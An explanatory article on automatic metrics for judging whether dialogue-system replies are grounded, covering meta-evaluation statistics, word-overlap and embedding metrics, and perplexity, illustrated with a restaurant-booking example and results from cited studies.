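# Measuring whether a dialogue system's replies are grounded in the conversation: automatic metrics and their blind spots

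## What counts as a grounded reply, and how a metric is tested

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person, in writing or in speech, such as a customer-service bot, a voice assistant or a general chatbot like ChatGPT. To find out whether a new version replies better than the old one, developers can ask people to rate the replies, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore usually save human evaluation for the end of a project and rely on automatic metrics until then (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*). An automatic metric is a procedure that turns a reply, together with some other text, into a number without anyone reading the reply.

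Early metrics came from machine translation and counted the words a reply shared with one a person had written. Researchers have since tried language-model probabilities, trained classifiers, checks against documents and checks on whether the user achieved their goal. Now a second language model often grades the replies. Current systems nearly always write fluently, but a fluent reply can still ignore what the user said, invent a fact or fail to help the user. People usually call a reply "grounded" if it has none of these faults.

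### Three requirements in one word

A grounded reply meets three requirements. It fits the history, meaning everything said earlier in the conversation. If the system has a source text (a document, record or set of facts to base its reply on), that text supports the reply's claims. And the reply serves the user's request. A reply can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, scored Google's chatbot model separately on sensibleness, groundedness and helpfulness. Sensibleness measures whether a reply makes sense in context and contradicts nothing said earlier. Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the outside world whose claims authoritative sources could support. Helpfulness measures whether users find a reply both correct and useful. Sensibleness alone is not enough, because a trivial program that answers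 every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "Ok" scores 70% on it, ahead of some large dialogue models of the time. Such generic replies, which fit almost any conversation, don't lower the groundedness score either, because it only counts replies that make claims about the outside world.

A reply can be supported by its source text and still be false. If a restaurant's booking record is wrong, a faithful reply repeats the mistake but is still "attributable", the term for full support in formal human labelling schemes. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, explains that in computer science, a reply that sticks to the documents provided is grounded even if they are the wrong documents. That standard doesn't work for lawyers, so the study labelled replies that cited rulings from an inapplicable jurisdiction "misgrounded".

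A reply can be supported by its source without answering the user's request, so this needs a separate check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Tao, Das, Haas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. The system replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report fully supports this reply, but the user learns nothing from it. In this benchmark, language models first judge whether the prompt supports a reply, then whether the reply answers the request. A reply that fails the second check counts as inaccurate even if it passes the first.

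Linguists and psychologists use "grounding" differently, to mean the work speakers do to establish that they understand each other. Clark and Brennan, quoted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), describe it as making what was said "part of their common ground". Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) argue in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that this meaning includes the engineers' one, and that most language-technology research leaves out the back-and-forth through which people reach that understanding.

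### A restaurant conversation

An example shows how the requirements differ. The system has one line of source text: "Green Fork. Friday: one table for two, 7 pm." The user writes, "There are two of us. Where can we eat vegetarian?" and the system answers, "The Green Fork is all vegetarian." The user then asks, "Can they take us on Friday?"

Some metrics compare the system's reply with a reference reply written by a person. In this example, the reference reply is "The Green Fork has a table at 7 on Friday," and there are four candidate replies to compare with it.

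| | Candidate reply | Fits the history | Source text supports it | Serves the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "They can seat you both at seven that evening" | yes | yes | yes |
| B | "The Green Fork has a table at 9 on Friday" | yes | no | no |
| C | "Sure, happy to help with that!" | loosely | makes no claim | no |
| D | "The Green Fork has a table at 7 on Friday. How many are you?" | no | yes | partly |

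A is the only candidate without errors, but it shares only the word "at" with the reference reply. B differs from the reference by a single digit, but that digit would make two people arrive at a restaurant two hours late. D begins with the reference reply word for word, then adds a question that the user already answered at the start of the conversation.

Scored by hand under LaMDA's definition, with the booking record as the authority, the four candidates have a groundedness of two thirds. Three of them make claims, and the record supports two of those three (A and D). C makes no claims, so it isn't counted. The FACTS procedure would reject B at the first check and C at the second. D would probably pass both, since it gives the answer and the record supports everything it asserts.

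### What a metric takes as input

Yeh and colleagues describe a metric as a function that takes the conversation history, the system's reply and a reference reply and returns a score. A reference-based metric needs the reference reply, while a reference-free metric uses only the history and the system's reply.

References are a limited standard because a conversation allows many good replies. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) gives the example of a user who asks whether the system has read Murakami's new novel. The reference reply is a no, followed by a question about the plot. The system replies that yes, it wasn't a favourite but was still enjoyable. Both replies are good, but they have hardly a word in common. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) found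 that collecting several references for each history brought metrics closer to human ratings, though nobody can write down every acceptable reply.

A metric's inputs also determine some of its blind spots. A checker that takes only the source text and the reply cannot detect the error in D, because its input doesn't include "There are two of us". It may also misjudge A, because "they" and "that evening" can't be interpreted without the conversation history.

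### Comparing a metric with people

Researchers need to test a metric before trusting it, a step they call meta-evaluation. They usually take conversation histories from an existing collection, have several systems reply to each, and ask people to rate the replies, often from 1 to 5. They then run the metric on the same replies and compare its scores with the human ratings.

The commonest comparison is Pearson's correlation. With x for the metric's scores, y for the human ratings and a bar for an average, it is

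r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw scores, so it measures only how well the orders match. Kendall's tau also compares order, and is based on the number of pairs that both columns rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders.

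When raters label replies "supported" or "unsupported", their agreement needs to be measured, but the raw percentage is misleading because it includes agreement by chance. Suppose two raters label 100 replies, each marks 90 as supported, and they agree on 84. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Here it is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, so the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

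A judge's scores can correlate with human scores without agreeing with them. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, point out that a judge who marks every answer too harshly by the same amount still correlates perfectly with people. They had 54 language models score answers against known correct ones. Of these, 36 correlated with the human average at 0.80 or better, and only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. Constant harshness doesn't matter when comparing two systems, but it does when a reply must reach a fixed score to be shown to the user.

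### Ranking systems and judging single replies

The choice of what to correlate matters even more. Researchers compare the metric's scores with human ratings reply by reply at the response level, while at the system level they average each system's scores and ratings first and then compare the averages. In the invented example below, three systems answer the same three questions, and each cell gives the human rating followed by the metric's score.

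| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Y | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Z | 3 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. When the nine replies are pooled, the correlation is 0. Within any one system it is −1, meaning the metric ranks that system's replies in exactly the wrong order. Computing the correlation across the three systems' replies to each question, then averaging over questions, gives 0.67. Each of these is a legitimate "correlation with human judgment", so a paper that reports only one without specifying which gives readers very little information.

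The choice matters with real data too. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined those four groupings with the three coefficients and applied the resulting twelve measures to 32 metrics. Different measures ranked the metrics differently. Pearson's correlation over all the pooled replies was the best at distinguishing between metrics, and grouping by system was the worst.

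Part of the reason is that there are so few systems to correlate. BLEU-4 is a score based on runs of up to four words shared with the reference reply. In one collection that Yeh and colleagues used, its correlation was 0.22 on single replies and 0.87 on system averages, but the second figure comes from only five systems and is not statistically significant. Two of their other collections had only two systems each, and a correlation between two points is almost always 1 or −1. One metric got −1 on the first of these collections and 1 on the second.

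A labeller that judges individual items badly can still rank systems fairly well. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), a study of document search, used a baseline that assumed documents were irrelevant. The baseline's agreement with human labels was worse than chance, yet on some measures its ranking of search systems correlated at 0.70 with the ranking based on human labels.

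Averaging over many verdicts does not reliably make up for a metric's errors on single ones. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models re-judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies that users had already voted on. Agreement on single verdicts was low throughout, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Two of the models still ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters did (tau 0.89), but another model's ranking had a tau of only 0.17.

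### What disagreement among raters does to the numbers

Each pair received one vote from one user, so some of that low agreement may come from noise in the votes, which no metric can predict. If a rating is the reply's true quality plus a random error, the reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. A metric that always returned the true quality would correlate with the ratings at the square root of their reliability. This is the highest correlation any predictor can reach, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) sets out.

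In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken-language tests, one trained rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.37, which puts the ceiling on a metric's correlation with them at about 0.61. For the average of 80 raters, the reliability was 0.98 and the ceiling 0.99. A single rater's scores correlated at 0.62 with that average. A metric's correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the best possible if the ratings come from one person, but only about as good as a single rater if they are the average of 80.

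A high correlation with human ratings is suspect when the raters barely agree with each other. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) describes practice conversations for medical students. Agreement between human raters on the coherence of 12 dialogues was slightly below zero, but a language model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human average. The Spearman correlation was 0.45. With so few dialogues and no consensus to predict, chance seems the more likely explanation for the 0.76.

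Noise in human ratings does not always explain why a metric correlates poorly with them, though. In *StoryMI* (2026), raters of generated therapy conversations agreed well on whether the therapist kept to the prescribed technique (kappa 0.79), but the language-model judges' scores were almost unrelated to the raters'.

Disagreement between human labellers can also make a metric look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset in which five people had labelled whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, the people scored 0.70 with each other and a language model scored 0.72 with their majority label, so the model seemed as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model scored 0.83 against their perfect 1. It matched them overall because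 of the contested items, where people agreed so little that almost any label would do as well as theirs. If two people disagree, a third label picked at random cannot make agreement worse. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for clear and contested items. A validation should at least include how well people agree with each other, as *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, does with its psychologists.

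### Why a metric needs testing again elsewhere

A metric that correlates well with human ratings on one set of conversations may not do so on another. Yeh and colleagues tested 23 metrics on ten datasets and found that most did best on the data their developers had first used. One metric, USR, had correlations of 0.41 and 0.44 on the two datasets published with it, but 0.06 on another set of everyday conversations. The metrics had been trained on particular topics, and many did poorly on longer conversation histories. Results also depended on the systems being tested. Word-overlap metrics did surprisingly well on replies from weak systems, whose failures were often plainly irrelevant, but poorly on replies from better systems. Subject matter had already affected results in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), where some metrics correlated weakly with human ratings on Twitter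 chat but none correlated significantly on technical support.

Language models used as judges have this problem too. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, objected that the standard collections were full of replies from obsolete chatbots, so a judge could do well by spotting errors that newer systems no longer make. They had three people rate 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. The raters found no fluency problems, but they did find faults in coherence, and GPT-4's coherence scores correlated with theirs at between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the prompt. Newer, stronger judges still give uneven results. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 passed 0.5 on whether a reply had the right meaning and complete information, but reached only about 0.35 on the reply's intention and style.

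The medical-training study shows that a metric's agreement with human scores can depend on which tasks are tested. The study used a language model to grade students against a checklist. Across all 14 exam stations, the model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with the human scores. Excluding the stations that involved analysing documents raised the correlation to 0.82.

The same caution applies to the restaurant example. A metric's correlation on small talk, where a bad reply is usually off topic, is almost no evidence that it would catch reply B, which is on topic and well written but wrong by one digit.

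## Word overlap with a reference reply

Three word-overlap metrics are common in dialogue research: BLEU and METEOR, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from automatic summarization. They take very little compute, and anyone who reruns them gets the same score. But using them assumes that a good reply will resemble the reference reply, which is roughly true of translations but often false in conversation. Some researchers also measure a reply's word overlap with the source text, as a rough check that the reply sticks to it.

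### The BLEU formula

BLEU starts with precision, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For n-grams of length n it is

pₙ = Σ min(count in reply, count in reference) / Σ count in reply

where both sums run over the distinct n-grams in the reply. Taking the smaller of the two counts is called clipping. Without it, the reply "table table table table" would have perfect single-word precision against the restaurant reference, because "table" does occur there. With clipping, only one of the four counts and the precision is 1/4.

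BLEU then takes the geometric mean of these precisions, usually for n from 1 to 4, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP. With c for the length of the reply and r for the length of the reference,

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

The brevity penalty is needed because precision alone favours very short replies. Every n-gram in "The Green Fork has" comes from the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the reply has four words and the reference has ten, so the penalty cuts the score to e^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

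A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a reply with no matching run of four words scores zero on BLEU-4, however many of its single words match. This matters less when scoring a whole test set with several references per sentence, as BLEU was designed to do, because developers add up the counts over all the sentences before dividing. To score single replies, they usually replace the zeros with a small constant, which is called smoothing.

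### Scoring the restaurant replies

In lower case and without punctuation, the reference reply is "the green fork has a table at 7 on friday", which is ten words. B also has ten words, and nine of them match. Because of its wrong digit, two of its nine two-word runs, three of its eight three-word runs and three of its seven four-word runs don't match. The precisions are therefore 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 1/4, and its fourth root is 0.71.

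D contains the whole reference plus four extra words, so its precisions are 10/14, 9/13, 8/12 and 7/11, and its score is 0.68. A and C share no two-word run with the reference, so they score 0.

ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE most common in dialogue research, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the reply and the reference, even with other words in between. Dividing that sequence's length by the length of the reply gives the precision, P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall, R. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

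| | Candidate reply | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct paraphrase | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| B | wrong time | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| C | generic reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | right time, needless question | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The reply with the wrong time scores highest on all three metrics. The correct paraphrase ties with the uninformative reply on BLEU-4 and scores slightly higher on the other two only because of the word "at". Reply D loses points only for its length. Its score would be the same if it ended with "See you both then" instead of a question the user had already answered, because the calculation doesn't use the conversation history.

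METEOR matches words between the two texts, counting synonyms and words with the same stem as well as exact matches, and then combines precision and recall. It lowers the score when the matching words are scattered rather than in long runs. If its dictionary lists "seven" as a synonym of "7", A gains a second match, but B still has nine.

A reply that contradicts the reference can also score high. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) use the reference "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year". Changing "Yes" to "No" still gives a BLEU score of 89 out of 100. In their other example, an appropriate reply in different words scores 3.

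A word's influence on BLEU depends on how often it occurs, regardless of what it contributes to the meaning. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) tested this on human-written image captions. Replacing every "a" with a placeholder cut BLEU from 20.0 to 9.2, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words cut it to 13.6. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered it by only 0.3 points.

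### Comparing word meanings

Embedding metrics are meant to give credit for paraphrases. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. Programs such as Word2Vec learn these vectors from large collections of text by tracking which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

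Word vectors can be used to compare whole replies in several ways. The embedding average takes the mean of the word vectors in each text and compares the two means. Vector extrema keeps the value furthest from zero at each position among the word vectors in a text. Common words tend to have values near zero because they appear in all kinds of contexts, so this method gives more weight to informative words. Greedy matching pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and averages the two results.

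None of these methods uses word order. "Friday is full but Saturday is free" and "Saturday is full but Friday is free" contain exactly the same words, so all three give the pair a perfect score.

BERTScore, a later metric, works much like greedy matching but takes its vectors from BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector depending on the words around it. Precision is the average, over the reply's tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any token in the reference. Recall is the same average over the reference's tokens, compared with the reply, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. BERTScore responds more to meaning than BLEU does. In the caption test by Caglayan and colleagues, removing random content words lowered BERTScore from 0.55 to 0.41, while removing every "a" lowered it to 0.48. BLEU fell more when every "a" was removed.

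Reply B still scores high. Suppose that nine of its tokens match perfectly and that "9" has a similarity of 0.8 to "7". Precision and recall are then both 9.8/10, and the score is 0.98. The two numbers are similar because restaurants offer tables at 7 and at 9 in otherwise identical sentences. As a result, the metric gives a reply with the wrong time almost the same score as one with the right time.

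*FinNuE* (2025) describes this weakness in financial text by comparing a statement that revenue rose by 4% with one that it rose by 40%. The language model's tokenizer often splits numbers into separate digits, and the matching step then pairs "4" with "40" because they look alike, so the score stays high despite the tenfold difference.

*MedMeta* (2026) found the same problem with whole conclusions. Six language models wrote conclusions from medical studies, once with the correct evidence and once with negated evidence, and BERTScore compared each conclusion with a reference. Average scores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the correct evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated evidence. For four of the six models, the conclusions based on negated evidence scored slightly higher.

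*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* suggests reading the older embedding metrics as measures of "topicality", or how close a reply stays to the topic of the reference. In one of its examples, a Twitter user says they have never felt sadder and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. In the reference reply, the other person says they have all day and are happy to listen. A system's reply, "i'm just so happy for you", scored well on the embedding metrics, probably because both replies use "i" a lot and "happy" has a similar vector to "welcome", but the human raters gave it a low score.

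### Human ratings on Twitter and Ubuntu

That study is still the best-known test of these metrics on dialogue. It used casual conversations from Twitter and technical-support conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. From each collection, the researchers took 20 conversation histories with five replies each: one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, two selected from existing replies by different retrieval systems, one generated by a neural network and one written by a person. This gave 100 replies per collection, ranging from nonsense to good.

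Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the conversation. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. When they split the remaining raters into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95, so the human ratings were consistent enough to test a metric against.

| Metric | Spearman correlation, Twitter | Spearman correlation, Ubuntu |
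|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On Twitter, the correlations for BLEU-2, BLEU-4 and the embedding metrics were statistically significant. On Ubuntu, none were.

Two findings make BLEU's modest success on Twitter less impressive. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, so the metric was ranking replies by the tiny values that smoothing produced. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", BLEU-2's correlation dropped from 0.36 to 0.20, so much of the original agreement came from tokens that have little to do with a reply's quality.

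Length also affected BLEU-2 scores. Replies less than about six words longer or shorter than the reference averaged 0.074, while the others averaged 0.042. People rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

The researchers explain the Ubuntu result by noting that correct answers there contain specific technical words, which the tested systems seldom produced. They add that valid replies to a technical question may also vary more than replies to a tweet. Both explanations are plausible. The sample is small, however. With 100 replies, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.52, and the 0.12 for BLEU-4 on Ubuntu is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.3. The study shows that these metrics are poor guides to single replies, but it can't show that they carry no information.

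It also warns that a large, precise gap between two systems' scores doesn't prove that the higher-scoring one is much better. On Ubuntu, one generating system scored 0.58 on the embedding average and a simpler one scored 0.13, each with a margin of error of 0.003. But on the same kind of conversation, the metric's correlation with human ratings was slightly negative.

### Adding more references

One reference can't represent all the good replies, but collecting more can help. Suppose a second person answers the restaurant question with "Yes, they can seat you at seven". If we score each reply against the reference it matches better, A's BLEU-4 rises from 0 to 0.35, so it no longer ties with the generic reply. B still scores 0.71 because it differs from the original reference by only one digit.

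*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* measured how much extra references help. The researchers paid people to write four more replies for each of 6,740 histories from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They then scored 500 replies against one reference and against all five. BLEU-2's Pearson correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and ROUGE-L's from 0.14 to 0.28. Most of the gain came from the first three to five references, and references beyond the eighth added little.

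In another of their examples, also set in a restaurant, a customer asks for the check, and the system replies that it will grab it and be right back. The original reference is a question about how everything was, so the system's reply gets a BLEU-2 score of 0.03 even though raters gave it full marks. With the four extra references, the score is 0.33.

The extra references also corrected the ranking of human replies. With a single reference, human replies had a lower average BLEU-2 score than three of the four systems, even though these were fairly weak systems from 2019. With five references, human replies clearly ranked first, at 0.16 against 0.11 for the best system.

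More references also help generic replies, since a vague sentence has more chances to match something. Caglayan and colleagues used the same five-reference test set and searched the training conversations for the sentence that would earn the highest BLEU score if a system gave it as every reply. They found "Where do you want to go?", which scored 3.8 out of 100 on BLEU-4, compared with 4.5 for a basic trained system and 6.2 for the best one. On METEOR it scored 10.9, above the basic system's 9.7 and just below the best system's 11.1.

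In *ΔBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) had tried a different fix by including bad references and labelling them as bad. For each conversation, they searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for similar messages and collected up to 15 of the replies as extra references. Raters judged how well each reply fitted its new conversation, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to +1. One reply that didn't fit, "the weather in russia is very cool", got −0.7. In ΔBLEU, a matching n-gram counts with the weight of the best-rated reference that contains it, so an n-gram found only in bad references lowers the score.

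This could catch reply B. If its wording were among the references with a weight of −1, nine of its words would count +1 and "9" would count −1, for a single-word precision of 8/10. Precision would fall further for the longer runs, to 5/9, 2/8 and 1/7, and the score would drop from 0.71 to 0.35. But someone has to anticipate the mistake, and a reply offering a table at 8 would still get 0.71.

On the Twitter data, ΔBLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with human ratings. Ordinary BLEU reached 0.34 with only the well-rated references and 0.26 with a single reference. Galley and colleagues compared pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies, and averaging over larger blocks raises the correlation, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.36 for BLEU-2 on single Twitter replies.

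### Tasks with fewer valid replies

Word overlap should work better where there are fewer good ways to answer. Some systems first decide what to convey, such as a restaurant's name and a time, and then a separate component puts it into words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* points out that this second step resembles translation, so BLEU may match human judgments better there, though it had no data to test this. BLEU became a routine metric for booking systems, alongside measures of whether the booking succeeded.

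Narrowing the task helps with replies like A, because there are fewer paraphrases to miss. It doesn't help with replies like B, and if anything makes them the typical error, since replies in a narrow task have nearly the same wording and differ mainly in their facts. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) describes a system that turns specified facts about video games into sentences. In one reply, the system gave a game's age rating twice, once correctly as "t (for teen)" and once as "t (for physical)". LaBSE, an embedding metric, scored the reply at 0.92, while BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, scored it at 0.61.

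A more promising approach is to remove the surrounding wording before comparing. *BALSAM* (2025), a set of Arabic tests for language models, found that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore generally matched human judgments better if a language model first extracted the bare answer from the reply. In the restaurant example, the metric would compare B's "9" with the reference's "7", so B's other words could no longer raise its score. A would also need a step that converts "seven" to "7". With these changes, the metric checks a fact and depends little on overlap in wording.

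### When the ranking comes out backwards

BLEU's defenders can fairly argue that it was never meant for single sentences and should be judged on whether it ranks whole systems correctly. The evidence on whether it does is contradictory. Yeh and colleagues found a system-level correlation of 0.87 for BLEU-4 on one collection, but Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, found −0.88. In their data, people tended to dislike talking to the chatbots that had higher BLEU-4 scores. The correlations for ROUGE-L and METEOR were also negative, at −0.80 and −0.32.

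Unreliable ratings do not explain the result. Crowd workers chatted with each bot for at least ten turns and rated the conversation on seven scales. The researchers filtered out workers who couldn't tell an ordinary bot from a deliberately broken one. A repeat of the whole study produced system scores that correlated at 0.97 with the first set.

The small number of systems is a bigger concern. The study tested five chatbot designs, each with and without a "persona" (a few sentences about the character it plays), making ten chatbots in all. Ji and colleagues do not state how many of the ten entered the correlation. With all ten, the 95% interval around −0.88 runs from about −0.57 to −0.97, and with only five it runs from almost zero to −0.99. Even the first interval is too narrow, because two versions of the same design are not independent. The correlation also compares overlap scores for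 replies to the fixed test conversations of ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, with ratings of live chats.

The negative sign may come from how the systems produce their replies, though the study did not test this. The chatbot that people liked best picks its replies from a store of human-written sentences, while the two designs that write replies word by word took the bottom four places. A stored sentence can suit the conversation perfectly but share hardly any words with the reference. Word-by-word systems of that period tended to fall back on common phrases, which match more often. The DailyDialog study's finding that human replies scored below three systems on a single reference also fits this explanation. If this is right, BLEU misranks systems most badly when they work in different ways, and is safer for comparing two versions of the same system.

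### Overlap scores on recent systems

Researchers still report these scores for dialogue. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that drafts replies in Hebrew and Arabic for online mental-health counsellors. The paper uses BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore to compare about 6,000 drafts with what the counsellors wrote. To protect people in crisis, the developers had to keep all evaluation on their own machines, so they could not use commercial language models as judges. The scores are even more common in summarization, where *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the recent conference papers it surveyed and BERTScore in 44%.

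Agreement with human ratings has not improved much. In *LEXARA-RF*, Palani and Setlur (2026) studied 120 replies from data-analysis assistants running on models such as the GPT-5 family and Claude Opus 4. The Spearman correlation with expert ratings was 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore. Their own checks, several of which recalculate the reply's figures from the underlying data, had a median correlation of 0.60. The comparison is a little unfair to the overlap scores because each reply included a chart, and comparing text can't detect errors in a chart.

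Zhang and Traum re-examined LAPDOG, a chatbot that looks up short stories to flesh out its persona and was trained using overlap scores. In its published results, LAPDOG beat a simpler baseline on all three overlap scores. In the re-examination, it led on only one, a count of shared words, and two human raters gave it an average of 2.45 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the baseline and 3.85 for the original human replies. The overlap scores' correlations with each rater's ratings were between −0.01 and 0.19. The test covered only 20 conversations, and the gap between the two systems was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that LAPDOG is worse. But it leaves little reason to believe that LAPDOG's higher overlap scores meant it was a better chatbot.

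The best recent evidence in BLEU's favour comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used 889 user requests to a public chatbot site, each with two competing replies and the user's vote for one of them. With five answers from other language models as references, the reply with the higher BLEU score was the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Two large models trained to predict human preferences picked the user's choice about 77% of the time. Always choosing the longer reply was right 65.1% of the time, so BLEU's advantage is real but smaller than it first looks.

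Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. References much longer than the replies also did badly. BLEU's success here seems to depend largely on the judgment of the model that wrote the reference. The task is also easier than correlating scores over single replies, because BLEU only has to choose between two answers to the same request. Those answers are often long, with facts and formatting that a strong reference is likely to share. In one example, users asked for the world's population in 2000, and the figure of 6.1 billion helped the correct answer win.

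Chang and colleagues then trained models using BLEU as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.6 on four tests of following instructions, up from 34.3 before training and close to the 45.9 it reached with a learned preference model as the reward. So rewarding overlap with a good reference can improve a model's answers, even though many individual answers get misleading scores. BLEU agreed poorly with the preference models on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same correct answer can be written in many ways.

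## Perplexity and why it can favour the less correct model

Perplexity also uses a reference reply, but it measures how well the system's language model predicts that reply, so the system doesn't have to write one of its own. It is easy to compute because training a language model consists largely of lowering its perplexity on the training text, and the same code can compute it for a test set. Nobody has to collect ratings.

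At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a reference reply of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | history, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

with natural logarithms. This is the same as one divided by the geometric mean of the n probabilities. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing blindly among ten tokens each time. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that predicts every token with certainty. Some papers report log-perplexity, the average inside the exponential, which has a minimum of 0.

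A few papers also compute perplexity on text that the model itself wrote. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), a study of models that imitate users, calls this "generated" perplexity, and calls perplexity on text written by people "human" perplexity. A model with low generated perplexity and high human perplexity is consistent with itself but predicts real people badly. In dialogue research, "perplexity" without further explanation usually means human perplexity.

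Perplexities are only comparable between models that split text into the same tokens. Suppose two models both give the whole reference reply in the restaurant example a probability of 0.009. If one splits the reply into ten tokens and the other into fourteen, their perplexities are 1.60 and 1.40, although the second model predicts the reply no better. For this reason, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Facebook's BlenderBot, warns readers not to compare the smallest model's perplexity with those of the two larger ones, which use a different vocabulary.

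### One wrong word in ten

The reference reply in the restaurant example is "The Green Fork has a table at 7 on Friday". Suppose that each word is one token and that two models predict the reply as follows.

| | Probability of each of the other nine words | Probability of "7" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent model | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.48 |
| Accurate model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.60 |

The fluent model has the better perplexity. But if it gives most of the remaining probability to "9" and always picks the most likely word, it will write reply B, with the wrong time. The accurate model will write the reference reply word for word, because no other word can have a higher probability than 0.6. Perplexity doesn't measure this difference because it isn't calculated from the replies the models would write.

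The accurate model would have the lower perplexity only if the fluent model's probability for "7" fell below about 2.3%. In a thirty-word reply with the same pattern, that probability would have to fall below about seven in a million. A fact has less effect on the comparison when more ordinary words surround it.

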